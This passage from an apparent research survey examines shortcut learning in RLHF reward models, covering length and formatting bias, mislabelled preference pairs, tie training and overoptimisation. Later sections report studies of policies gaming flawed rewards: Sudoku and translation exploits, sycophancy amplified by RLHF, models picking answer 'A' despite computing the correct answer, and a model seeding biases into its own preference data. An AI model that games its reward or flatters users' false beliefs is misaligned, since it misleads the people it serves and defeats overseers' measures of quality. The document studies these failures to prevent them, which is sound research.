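For length, Singhal and colleagues found good evidence that easy pairs are the biased ones. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models for several epochs. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and averaged the difference over every epoch but the first. A large positive average means the pair was easy for the model, and a large negative one means the model was confidently wrong. Most averages were close to zero, so the models learned little from most of the data.

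They then grouped the pairs by this average and checked how often the longer response was the preferred one. That share rose almost in proportion to the model's confidence. When a model was confidently wrong, it had usually favored the longer response. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, where length also explained almost all of the policy's gain in reward. But the analysis covered only length, and some pairs may have been easy because the longer response was clearly better.

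If easy pairs mainly teach the shortcut, a reward model should improve without them. Singhal and colleagues trained a new reward model on only the low-confidence pairs, about half of the data. It is unclear from their description whether this half included the confident errors, which debiasing would weight most. They also tried balancing the data by length, and random pairing, which adds pairs where a rejected response is labeled better than a good response to a different prompt. The table gives each reward model's accuracy and the correlation between reward and length.

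| Training data | WebGPT | Technical answers | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With random pairing | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

Removing the easy pairs lowered accuracy on all three datasets and left most of the length correlation in place on two. Simulated judges preferred the resulting policies to ordinary ones in 44% of comparisons on WebGPT and on technical answers, and in 50% on dialogue. Discarding half the data is cruder than reweighting it, but the results give no sign that reward models learn quality better from the remaining pairs.

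Balancing had mixed effects. On technical answers, the policy wrote shorter responses than before policy training (148 tokens, down from 203) and beat the ordinary policy in 57% of comparisons. On dialogue, it won only 44%, and on WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than chance.

Only random pairing reduced the correlation on every dataset without lowering accuracy. Policies trained with it won 49%, 58% and 44% of comparisons on the three datasets. The pairs it adds are very easy, since a model only has to identify which response fits the prompt. A weak learner would probably also get them right, and debiasing would then give less weight to the pairs that had weakened the length shortcut.

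### Mislabelled pairs and matters of taste

A reward model may get a pair confidently wrong because a shortcut misled it or because the annotator picked the worse response. Annotation errors are common. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons.

To find unreliable labels, Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and, for each pair, averaged the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning the rejected response scored higher. When GPT-4 relabelled held-out pairs, it agreed with the original label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54% of those with averages near zero, and 16% of the 500 with the lowest averages. A reward model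 trained only on the pairs with the lowest averages did worse than chance on the validation set, and reversing those pairs' labels improved it.

This suggests that most confident errors are mislabelled pairs, but the judge may share the models' biases. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2025), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4 generally prefers longer answers, bold text and lists more strongly than people do. If an annotator rightly chose a short, plain answer, the reward models and GPT-4 might both prefer the longer one, and a useful bias-conflicting pair would look mislabelled. Distinguishing such pairs from mislabelled ones would require new, careful human labels.

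Other pairs are hard because neither response is better. In one of Wang, Zheng and colleagues' examples, a user wants help planning an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests them, and the other asks what kind of program they want. The ten models' average score difference between the two responses was 0.003. Giving this pair more weight would mainly teach the main model one annotator's taste.

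### How many confident errors are flips

Suppose that annotators pick the worse response at random in a fraction f of pairs, and call these labels flips. Let s be the share of pairs in which the weak learner picks the truly better response. It disagrees with the label when it is right and the label is flipped, or when it is wrong and the label is correct. The share of its errors that are flips is therefore

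s f / [ s f + (1 − s)(1 − f) ].

The table sets f to 25%, which treats every pair that Wang, Zheng and colleagues' models opposed as a flip. It also assumes that the weak learner always gives its choice a probability of 0.9. The last column shows the share of total training weight that flips receive under example reweighting, compared with 25% in ordinary training.

| Weak learner picks the better response | Agrees with the label | Flips among its errors | Flips' share of training weight |
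|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 33% | 32% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 50% | 44% |
| 90% | 70% | 75% | 60% |

A weak learner that always chose the longer response would agree with 56% to 63% of the labels in Singhal and colleagues' datasets. If a quarter of those labels were flips, flips would account for between 35% and 52% of its disagreements with the labels. The share rises as the weak learner gets better at recognising quality, because it makes fewer real mistakes and more of the disagreements come from annotators' mistakes. The share is lower in cleaner data. With 5% flips, a weak learner that picks the better response 75% of the time would have only 14% flips among its disagreements.

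Flips also make overconfidence more dangerous. With 25% flips, annotators choose the better response only 75% of the time, even when the right answer is obvious. If the weak learner gives the better response a probability of 0.9, the main model's best score difference is logit 0.75 − logit 0.9 = −1.10, so it would learn to prefer the worse response.

### Methods that trust the easy pairs

Research on noisy labels recommends the opposite of debiasing. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), Zhang, Jing and colleagues sorted preference pairs into three kinds by tracking a reward model's loss on them over several epochs. Robust pairs had a consistently low loss, non-robust pairs had a high loss and low accuracy, and ambiguous pairs had a fluctuating loss and near-random predictions. They trained a reward model on a subset of each kind and a policy with each reward model, then had GPT-4 compare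 the policies' responses with reference responses.

| Reward model's training pairs | Helpfulness: wins and losses | Harmlessness: wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 40.7%, 21.6% | 64.3%, 17.7% |
| Full dataset | 32.0%, 25.0% | 40.3%, 20.7% |
| Non-robust | 20.3%, 30.0% | 34.0%, 20.0% |
| Ambiguous | 25.3%, 47.4% | 23.3%, 18.0% |

The easy pairs alone gave better policies than the full dataset, and the hard ones gave worse policies. Their method, collaborative reward modelling, builds on this result by training two reward models together. In each batch, each model selects the pairs on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on those. For models trained on HH-RLHF with no added noise, discarding 20% of each batch this way raised RewardBench accuracy from 66.5% to 77.6%.

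These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that easy pairs are mostly harmful. They do not rule out shortcuts, though, because GPT-4's bias towards length and formatting may have favoured the policies trained on easy pairs. Collaborative reward modelling could also strengthen a shortcut. If both models have learned to score longer answers higher, each will discard pairs in which a shorter answer won, so neither will be trained on the evidence against this shortcut.

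A more gradual approach is to lower a pair's weight only when the model strongly disagrees with its label. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, do this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses β log(π/π_ref), the scaled log ratio between the policy and its starting point, as an implicit reward. Luo and colleagues give each pair a reliability weight, w, and model the probability of its label as

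w p + (1 − w)(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the policy's implicit reward gives to the label. With w = 1 the pair counts as in ordinary DPO, with w = 0.5 it has no influence, and with w = 0 its label is reversed.

Pairs that the policy agrees with keep a weight of 1. In the language model experiment, the weight of a pair that the policy contradicts by two standard deviations drops to about 0.66 after the first update. Example reweighting would instead reduce the weight most for pairs that the weak learner agrees with. If the weak learner contradicted a label to a similar degree, giving it a probability of 0.12, the pair would keep 88% of its weight, while a pair whose label had a probability of 0.88 would keep 12%.

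Luo and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the labels in a set of about 20,000 preference pairs and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on them. With 30% flipped, the ordinary DPO policy won 34.5% of comparisons against DPO trained on the original labels, while the reliability-weighted policy won 55.1%. With no added flips, the reliability-weighted policy still won 52.8%. A reward model judged these comparisons, so the gains may partly reflect its biases.

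Identifying individual flips was much harder. Only 24% to 50% of the pairs flagged as unreliable were real flips, and some uncertainty is unavoidable with one label per pair. Luo and colleagues prove that, if flips and correct labels are equally likely, even a test that uses the true scores errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the score difference. For a difference of 2, the error probability is 12%.

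Their simulations also flip some labels based on a feature unrelated to the true preference. This creates a shortcut, because the feature now helps predict the label. Reliability weighting reduced the angle between the learned and true preference directions only from 0.59 to 0.57, whereas correcting all the flipped labels reduced it to 0.15. Lowering the weight of suspicious labels works much better for random mistakes than for mistakes that many annotators share.

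### Simple features that people want

A feature can be easy to learn and still be a good reason to prefer a response. In the example with the strongest preference from Wang, Zheng and colleagues, a user asks for a singer's home address. One response refuses and the other supplies an address, and the ten models favoured the refusal by 9.16 on average. A weak learner could get this pair right from the word "No", but the label should still reward the refusal. Answering the user's question is similarly easy to detect and clearly desirable.

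Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, found that much of what reward models learn is available early in a response. They cut both responses in each pair to the same fraction of their original length and trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on the shortened responses. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training dataset | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
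|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% |
| SHP (written and ranked by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 67.1% |

Some large changes don't show up in the totals. When training used only the first 40% of each Skywork response, accuracy rose from 70% to 81% on reasoning but fell from 81% to 70% on chat. Qi and colleagues warn that learning from the opening alone is a shallow kind of alignment that may move models further from human values.

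A model that sees only the opening of a response is a less suitable weak learner than the hypothesis-only model in NLI, because the first half of an answer can already show that it is relevant, polite or correct. Debiasing against such a model would remove much of the real signal. The experiment does not measure how much of what the model learns is a shortcut, because cutting both responses by the same fraction leaves the longer one longer, so length can still serve as a cue.

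A preference for formatting may be only partly a bias. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found lists in 39% of preferred responses and 32% of rejected ones on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. A list often makes an answer easier to read, so this mild preference may be justified. But one reward model chose the version with bold text in 95.5% of pairs that were otherwise identical. The right correction is to reduce the weight on formatting, but a weak learner cannot determine from the labels by how much.

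A reward model can also favour simple features that annotators do not. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2026) examined length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. On average, these features correlated at −0.12 with human preferences but at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. A weak learner trained on the human labels would, if anything, learn to score these features slightly negatively, so it could not reveal that the reward model favours them.

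### Rare patterns and the cost of deleting them

A few biased pairs can create a strong bias. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the preferred response differed only in having bold text or a list. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs of responses that differed only in formatting.

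With no added pairs, the reward model preferred the bold version 57.5% of the time and the list version 51%. Adding about 500 pairs favouring bold text to the original 71,600 (0.7% of the data) raised the preference for bold to 88%. For lists, adding about 100 pairs (0.14%) raised the preference to 71.5%.

Utama and colleagues train the weak learner on 2,000 random examples. A sample of that size would contain about 14 of the pairs favouring bold text, or three of those favouring lists, so the weak learner could easily miss a bias that the main model learns from the full dataset. There would also be no bias-conflicting pairs to upweight, since the pattern appears only in preferred responses.

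Deleting the affected pairs can lower accuracy. In another experiment, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues started from data that still contained these patterns and removed every pair with bold text or a list in either response. This brought both preferences close to 50%, but it discarded 57% of the data. Accuracy fell in all four RewardBench categories, including a drop from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety. Some of the loss may come from having less data. When they instead kept all the pairs and penalised the correlation between reward and formatting, the bias was almost as low and safety accuracy was 82.9%. That method requires counting the bold words and list items, so it works only for patterns that someone has already identified.

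### Spurious features without simple patterns or wrong labels

Reward models can learn spurious features even from unlimited, correctly labeled data. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) shows this for DPO with log-linear policies, whose implicit reward is a weighted sum of features. The paper identifies two causes, which are mean bias, where preferred responses have more of the spurious feature on average, and leakage, where differences in the spurious feature correlate with differences in quality.

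A reward with one weight for quality and one for a spurious feature shows how the two interact. Write μ_c and μ_s for the average differences in quality and in the spurious feature between chosen and rejected responses. Let σ_cc and σ_ss be the average squares of those differences, and σ_cs the average of their product. When score differences are small, the Bradley-Terry loss is roughly quadratic, and the best weights are

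w_s = 2(σ_cc μ_s − σ_cs μ_c) / (σ_cc σ_ss − σ_cs²),

w_c = 2(σ_ss μ_c − σ_cs μ_s) / (σ_cc σ_ss − σ_cs²).

The spurious weight, w_s, is zero only if mean bias and leakage happen to cancel. The formula does not depend on how simple the feature is. Simplicity matters in a real network, since a correlated feature that is harder to learn than the task may do little harm. But a complex feature can also receive weight if the network is able to represent it.

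The formula also shows that leakage remains after balancing, when longer and shorter responses win equally often by equal margins and μ_s is zero. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) notes the same problem with its own method, which cancels a mean bias. If better answers also tend to be longer, σ_cs is positive and w_s becomes negative, so the reward model penalises length when two answers are equally good, even though its overall correlation with length is close to zero.

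Moya, Semendinger and colleagues propose also training on ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features. Each response in a tie wins half the time, so ties leave μ_s and σ_cs unchanged and increase only σ_ss. Suppose μ_c = 0.5, μ_s = 0.3, σ_cc = σ_ss = 1 and σ_cs = 0.2. The weights are then 0.92 on quality and 0.42 on the spurious feature. Adding enough ties to raise σ_ss to 4 changes the weight on quality to 0.98 and the weight on the spurious feature to 0.10.

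One experiment compared ordinary DPO with tie training on a language model with 1 billion parameters that chose between two hotels. In the training data, meaningful features such as hotel ratings correlated with irrelevant ones such as street numbers. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, reports that ordinary DPO performed poorly once those correlations weakened or reversed, and that tie training performed much better.

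In *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues show that a tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally, and that its effect on the spurious weights grows with the score difference. Under a Gaussian assumption about the ties, the best way to select them using only the model's scores is to pick those with the largest differences, where the model is most confident although it should be indifferent. In their experiments, selected ties reduced reliance on spurious features as much as a larger number of random ones.

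### Assumptions that could replace simplicity

Tie training relies on someone recognising equally good responses, not on shortcuts being easy. In principle, annotators could do this without naming a shortcut. They could mark a pair like the one about the running routine as a tie, which would train the reward model to be indifferent between the two responses, whereas reweighting would teach it one person's taste. But Moya, Matlia and colleagues built their ties by altering a preferred response, which requires knowing what to alter. Ties that annotators find would cover only the features that happen to differ between the paired responses, and annotators who share a bias may not recognise a tie.

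Another approach relies on disagreement between annotators. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* assumes that each annotator's reward depends on some of the hidden features behind a response. If one annotator uses features 1 to 4 and another uses features 3 to 5, they share features 3 and 4. The paper proves that the features shared by all annotators can be recovered, up to an invertible transformation, if the rewards are linear and the annotators' weights vary enough. The shared features are the non-spurious ones if every annotator uses all the non-spurious features and no spurious feature influences every annotator.

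This result doesn't require shortcuts to be simple or named, but both of its conditions are hard to meet. If one annotator never checks facts, the shared features exclude accuracy. If every annotator is swayed by a confident tone, the method treats that tone as part of quality. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues' data suggest that if the annotators were people and GPT-4, the method could remove GPT-4's preference for emojis and links, which people do not share, but not its preference for length, bold text and lists, which they do. The paper presenting the method includes experiments only for the case where researchers have a measurable stand-in for the spurious feature, so its result for unknown features remains theoretical.

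Developers could also use a small set of trusted comparisons to decide which training pairs to weight more heavily. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, calculate how changing each training pair's weight would affect the trained reward model's loss on a trusted set, then adjust the weights to reduce that loss. They trained on 155,577 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Their trusted set was 6,796 science, maths and coding pairs labelled by qualified people or automatic checks. Loss on separate test pairs of the same kind as the trusted set fell from 0.66 to 0.56. Weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters.

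This method raises a hard pair's weight if training on the pair improves performance on trusted data and lowers it if performance gets worse, so it can in principle separate bias-conflicting pairs from pairs with flipped labels. For this to work, the trusted set must contain pairs in which the shortcut fails. If longer answers usually win there too, the method will favour pairs that reinforce the length shortcut.

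## Shortcuts that appear only when a policy is optimised

Trusted comparisons and a weak learner's predictions can only change how much weight existing pairs get. Neither helps much with a shortcut that rarely appears in those pairs, but policy training can make even a rare shortcut common.

### How a rare response becomes the usual one

The policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward has an exact formula, which Liu and colleagues give in their survey of RLHF:

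π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1.

Suppose that one in a thousand of the starting policy's responses has a certain feature, and that the reward model scores these responses 2 points above the rest although they are no better. With β = 0.2, optimisation multiplies their odds by e^10, or about 22,000, so they become 96% of the output. The KL penalty does not prevent this, because it is only 1.29 points while the average reward rises by 1.91. The excess score a feature needs in order to spread grows slowly as the feature gets rarer. A feature that starts at one in a thousand needs 1.4 excess points to reach half of the output, and one that starts at one in a million needs 2.8.

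If annotators compare responses from the starting policy, 100,000 preference pairs contain 200,000 responses, about 200 of which have the one-in-a-thousand feature. A weak learner trained on 2,000 pairs, the number Utama and colleagues used, would get about four of these responses. An excess of 2 points corresponds to winning 88% of comparisons, so responses with the feature would probably win at least three of the four. But if annotators didn't care about the feature, that would still happen 31% of the time. The main model trains on all 200 examples, so it can learn a preference that the weak learner misses, as with the few bold-text pairs added in Zhang, Xiong and colleagues' experiment.

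The formula describes perfect optimisation. Real training stops earlier and can only reinforce responses that the policy generates, so it may never find a one-in-a-million feature. Picking the best of 64 responses, as Fein and colleagues did, optimises even less. If one in a thousand of the policy's responses has a feature, at most about 6% of the selected responses will have it, even if the reward model always ranks responses with that feature first. Good results with best-of-64 selection are therefore weak evidence about rare shortcuts.

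Average scores can also be misleading. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to work out when training makes a policy agree more often with users' false beliefs. Under weak optimisation, agreement increases if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections, but under strong optimisation a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose 99% of agreeing responses score 0.5 below the corrections and 1% score 2 above them. Training then lowers the odds of agreement by a third when β = 1, but raises them 220-fold when β = 0.2.

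Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer. For 30% to 40% of the prompts, responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average than correct ones. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger sample made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The test can forecast the effect of optimisation only on behaviours that somebody has already thought to measure.

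*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that the gap between a reward model's score and true quality grows predictably with optimisation. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO and related methods degrade in a similar way. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for rewards based on written grading criteria. In a medical experiment, the proxy score and a more trustworthy score rose together until about step 240. The trustworthy score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the proxy kept rising to 72%.

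A policy can get worse in one respect while its overall quality score rises. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies robots trained on learned visual rewards, describes cases in which the robot succeeds at its task more often while one specific kind of failure also becomes more common. A developer who tracks only overall quality would miss that failure.

### Four ways a shortcut can relate to the data

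How much a weak learner helps depends on how the shortcut appears in the preference data.

| Shortcut in the preference data | What the weak learner does | Result for the main model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, common and correlated with the label | Learns it | Relies on it less, if some pairs contradict it |
| Present but rare | Sees too few examples to learn it | Can learn it from the full dataset |
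| Predictive but complex | Lacks the capacity or training to learn it | Can learn it |
| Absent | Has nothing to learn from | Extrapolates, however the pairs are weighted |

Length is the standard example of a shortcut that a weak learner catches. Developers could train the weak learner on more pairs to catch a rare shortcut, but it would then also learn more about quality. They could instead limit the model's size, as Sanh and colleagues did, which allows training on every pair, but a small model may not learn a feature that affects only 0.2% of them.

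Complexity is harder to judge in advance. Fein and colleagues sorted the failures of five strong reward models by whether a linear correction can reduce them. A weak learner might plausibly miss the biases that resist correction, although a bias that resists linear correction can still be easy for a small network to learn.

When a shortcut is absent from the data, a simple argument shows that reweighting cannot help. Take two reward models that give the same scores to every response in the preference data. One also scores text with tripled spaces correctly, and the other gives it a bonus, but no response in the data has tripled spaces. Write d_i for the score difference on pair i, ℓ for the loss and w_i for the pair's weight. The total loss is

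L = Σ w_i ℓ(d_i).

Both models have the same d_i on every pair, so they have the same loss however the pairs are weighted. The product of experts adds the weak learner's logit to each d_i, so their losses stay equal. The choice between the models depends on pretraining, architecture and chance. Reweighting can still change how a network scores tripled spaces, because the network's parameters affect all responses, but nothing in the data pushes that change in the right direction.

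Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, call the missing condition latent positivity, meaning every combination of the features that matter must have some chance of appearing in the data. In one experiment, they defined a reward that depended on a response's truthfulness and how well it followed instructions, and varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on test pairs similar to the training data, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs where the correlation was negative.

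In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar removed all the counterexamples from the training data. Simulated annotators who cared about helpfulness saw only ordinary requests, and those who cared about harmlessness saw only prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. All three reward models trained on these data scored just below 55% when tested with the objectives and prompts swapped, including one trained to ignore the type of prompt. That model outperformed the other two only when the training data included some swapped examples.

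More data of the same kind may not provide that evidence. In a robotics experiment, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) increased the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000, but the standard reward models improved only slightly before levelling off. The paper attributes this to their growing reliance on spurious features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting comparisons that vary one feature at a time.

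### Reward gaming in small text generators

The most controlled demonstrations are several years old. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) used small, specialised models and planted known flaws in the reward's training data. In their artificial task, the model completed a Sudoku grid, and the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the grid was valid.

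In one version, 500 of the million training grids were invalid but labelled "valid". All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The classifier was right on 99.3% of test grids, but it accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. During reinforcement learning, the share of the policy's grids ending in 7 rose to about 85%, and fewer than 15% were valid. A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid had produced valid grids 75% of the time.

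If a weak learner trained on 2,000 of these grids, on average one would be mislabelled. If it trained on all the data, it could easily learn the pattern. But the main model would still have no correctly labelled grids ending in 7 from which to learn that the digit is irrelevant.

Another version used a cue that a weak learner would pick up immediately. In 99.9% of the invalid grids, the last nine numbers contained a repeat, and the classifier learned to look for one. Early in training, about nine in ten of the policy's grids had no such repeat. These grids received an average reward of at least 0.98, although 93% of them were invalid. Having no repeat in the last row is necessary for a valid Sudoku but not sufficient. If debiasing removed this cue from the main model, the policy might exploit the opposite error by writing grids full of repeats.

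In the last version, every training grid ended in 1, so the training data covered only part of the input space. The classifier wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, and 659 in 1,000 that ended in another digit. The policy's reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of its grids were valid. In their Sudoku experiments, Pang and colleagues chose the KL penalty strength that gave the highest learned reward. This favours gaming, so a stronger penalty might have given less extreme results.

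Real annotations led to similar failures. Experts had marked the errors in existing Chinese-to-English translations, and a model trained on their marks rewarded each token based on how likely it was to be error-free. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as error-free. As reinforcement learning went on, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters. BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, never exceeded 21.0 in these runs, compared with 23.1 before reinforcement learning.

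In other runs, the policy overused the word "conduct", writing, for example, that countries "conduct the evidence" of a virus. The word made up 0.01% of the tokens in the reward data, and about 95% of its uses were marked correct. A weak learner's training set of 2,000 sentences of 30 tokens each would contain it about six times.

Pang and colleagues also found rewards that failed on text unlike their training data. One scored whether a summary was faithful to several articles, and its training data contained no summaries shorter than seven tokens. More than 90% of the trained policy's summaries were empty or one or two tokens long. Another reward scored translations, and only 58 of its 247,157 training examples repeated more than 40% of their three-token sequences. For long inputs, it gave translations this repetitive an average score of 42.7, slightly higher than the 42.3 it gave to those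 with little repetition. The policy's translations of long inputs became more repetitive as the score rose, even with a strong KL penalty.

### Reward models that agree until a policy is trained

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalisation gap" for the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimised policy's outputs.

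In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models trained on the same data differ. For each task and model size, they pretrained five copies of T5, an older language model, with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times. On the two tasks that used preference pairs, the accuracy of the 25 resulting reward models had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Training a policy against one reward model increased the disagreement.

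Such disagreement is useful because averaging several reward models cancels errors that only one of them makes. In a summarisation test with the 3-billion-parameter models, responses selected by a single reward model beat those from the starting policy 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models from different pretraining runs raised this to 90%.

All five reward models shared some errors, which averaging could not remove. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After policy training, the share rose to about 50% with three of the five reward models and with their average. Summaries became twice as long, although annotators had only slightly preferred longer ones. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves towards outputs on which all the reward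 models extrapolate in the same wrong way. The reward models were small by current standards, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

The lists are a difficult case for a weak learner. They were about equally common in preferred and rejected responses, so the format alone barely predicted the label, and a weak learner would have had little reason to learn a preference for it. (Equal overall rates could still hide a preference on certain prompts.)

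A weak learner might help outside the training data if it shares errors with an ordinary reward model. If developers trained the two separately and subtracted the weak learner's score from the reward model's, any error common to both would shrink, even on unfamiliar responses. Training the main model with a product of experts does not guarantee this, because the combined loss covers only the training pairs. However, subtraction would also remove some of the reward for quality and add the weak learner's own errors with the sign reversed.

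### Shortcuts that the policy learns for itself

A policy can learn a shortcut even when every reward it receives is correct. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. In one task, a separate model scored the sentiment of each continuation, and GPT-2 earned the reward for positive text if the prompt contained a rating above 6 out of 10 and for negative text otherwise. The word "review" before the rating was a spurious clue that did not affect the reward.

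Cruz and colleagues measured how easily the model could detect each feature and varied the share of counterexamples, training prompts in which the spurious feature appeared without the real one. Without counterexamples, the policy tended to rely on whichever feature was easier to detect. The harder the real feature was to detect, the more counterexamples the policy needed. They had to make up 1% of the training data in a task based on the words "film" and "movie", 5% in the task with ratings, and 50% in one based on counting whitespace.

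This supports the assumption that networks learn simple features first, and extends it to reinforcement learning. But the shortcut was in how the policy read its prompts, so debiasing the reward model would not have removed it. GPT-2 is very old, and Cruz and colleagues left out runs that failed to produce a good policy, so the thresholds may not apply to current models.

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, found that similar shortcuts affect some newer models much more than others. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and made option A the correct answer to all 1,266 training questions. The reward depended only on the response's format and whether the chosen option was correct. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

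Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the answers right, about what guessing would give. The same model trained on shuffled options got 67% right. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy also fell, from 82% to 31%, but some larger Qwen2.5 models kept their accuracy. Several models worked out the right number but still chose A. According to an AI judge, Qwen2.5-3B did this on 66% of questions. On 50 questions from subjects other than maths, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, up from 27%.

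Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone does not determine which models are susceptible. A small weak learner that chooses A every time would not show whether the main model will do the same. Reweighting could not have corrected the problem either, because option A was right on every training question. A weak learner that always chose A with the same confidence would give every question the same weight, so the balance of the data would not change.

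### Biases that a model plants in its own preference data

The responses that annotators compare often come from the model that developers are about to train. If that model's better responses share an irrelevant feature, annotators will choose responses with that feature more often, even though none of them prefers the feature itself. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built such a model in *Alignment Tampering*. When a prompt contained "can you", the model wrote either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not, with roughly equal probability.

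GPT-4.1 ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst response to each prompt formed a preference pair. Only the preferred response mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. Human annotators produced a similar imbalance. But when two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. The reward model trained on the pairs scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such comparisons. Policy training then raised the share of responses that mentioned "AI" from 19.4% to 100%.

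This shortcut is simple and common, so a weak learner would very likely learn it. The dataset came from 5,120 prompts, so only about six pairs directly contradicted the shortcut. In most of the other pairs, either both responses mentioned "AI" or neither did, and the main model could learn about quality from those. A weak learner that had learned only the keyword might therefore work well here.

Existing methods for making reward models more robust involved a trade-off between limiting the bias and improving quality. With InfoRM, which aims to filter out unknown spurious features, the share of responses mentioning "AI" never rose above 59%, but the policy beat the starting model in only 64% of comparisons. With WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, the policy won more than 90% of comparisons, but every response mentioned "AI". Collecting new comparisons from the trained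 policy eventually slowed the growth of the bias, but also lowered quality somewhat.

Even a perfectly debiased reward model would not have stopped "AI" from becoming more common in the policy's responses. Hahm and colleagues tested four outside reward models, all of which preferred responses without "AI" when the content was similar. When these models picked the best response from a larger set, the keyword still became more common, because the responses that contained it were better. The biased reward model had a much smaller effect on policies without this link between keyword and quality, raising the share of responses mentioning "AI" from 10.0% to 21.4% for one and from 11.0% to 15.0% for another. The comparison is rough because these were different models from the original one, but it suggests that much of the amplification came from the policy's own responses, which debiasing a reward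 model does not change. Hahm and colleagues trained the link into their model deliberately, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces it.

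## Updating the weak model as the policy changes

A shortcut absent from the original preference data becomes visible once a policy exploits it, because it then appears in many of the policy's responses. Developers could collect comparisons of those responses, debias the reward model again, and repeat this as the policy changes. Lamparth and colleagues give a theoretical reason to do so. They prove that, unlike scores on fixed audit data, measurements on the optimised policy's own responses can show whether a correction worked, at least for the measured features.

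### The procedure and its costs

One round would have five steps:

1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Ask annotators which response in each pair is better.
3. Train a new weak learner on these pairs.
4. Train a new main reward model on all the pairs collected so far, using a product of experts with the weak learner.
5. Train the policy on the main reward model's scores alone, then return to step 1.

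Nobody appears to have published a test of this procedure. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the same loop without the weak learner. It used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of annotators and as the measure of true quality. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the trained reward models had 70 or 160 million. Each of the four rounds added comparisons for 1,000 prompts.

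In the first round, true quality collapsed once the policy moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, it no longer collapsed at the same distance. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. The best results came from training the reward model on every pair collected so far and restarting the policy from its original checkpoint each round. Policies that continued from the previous round's checkpoint often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation.

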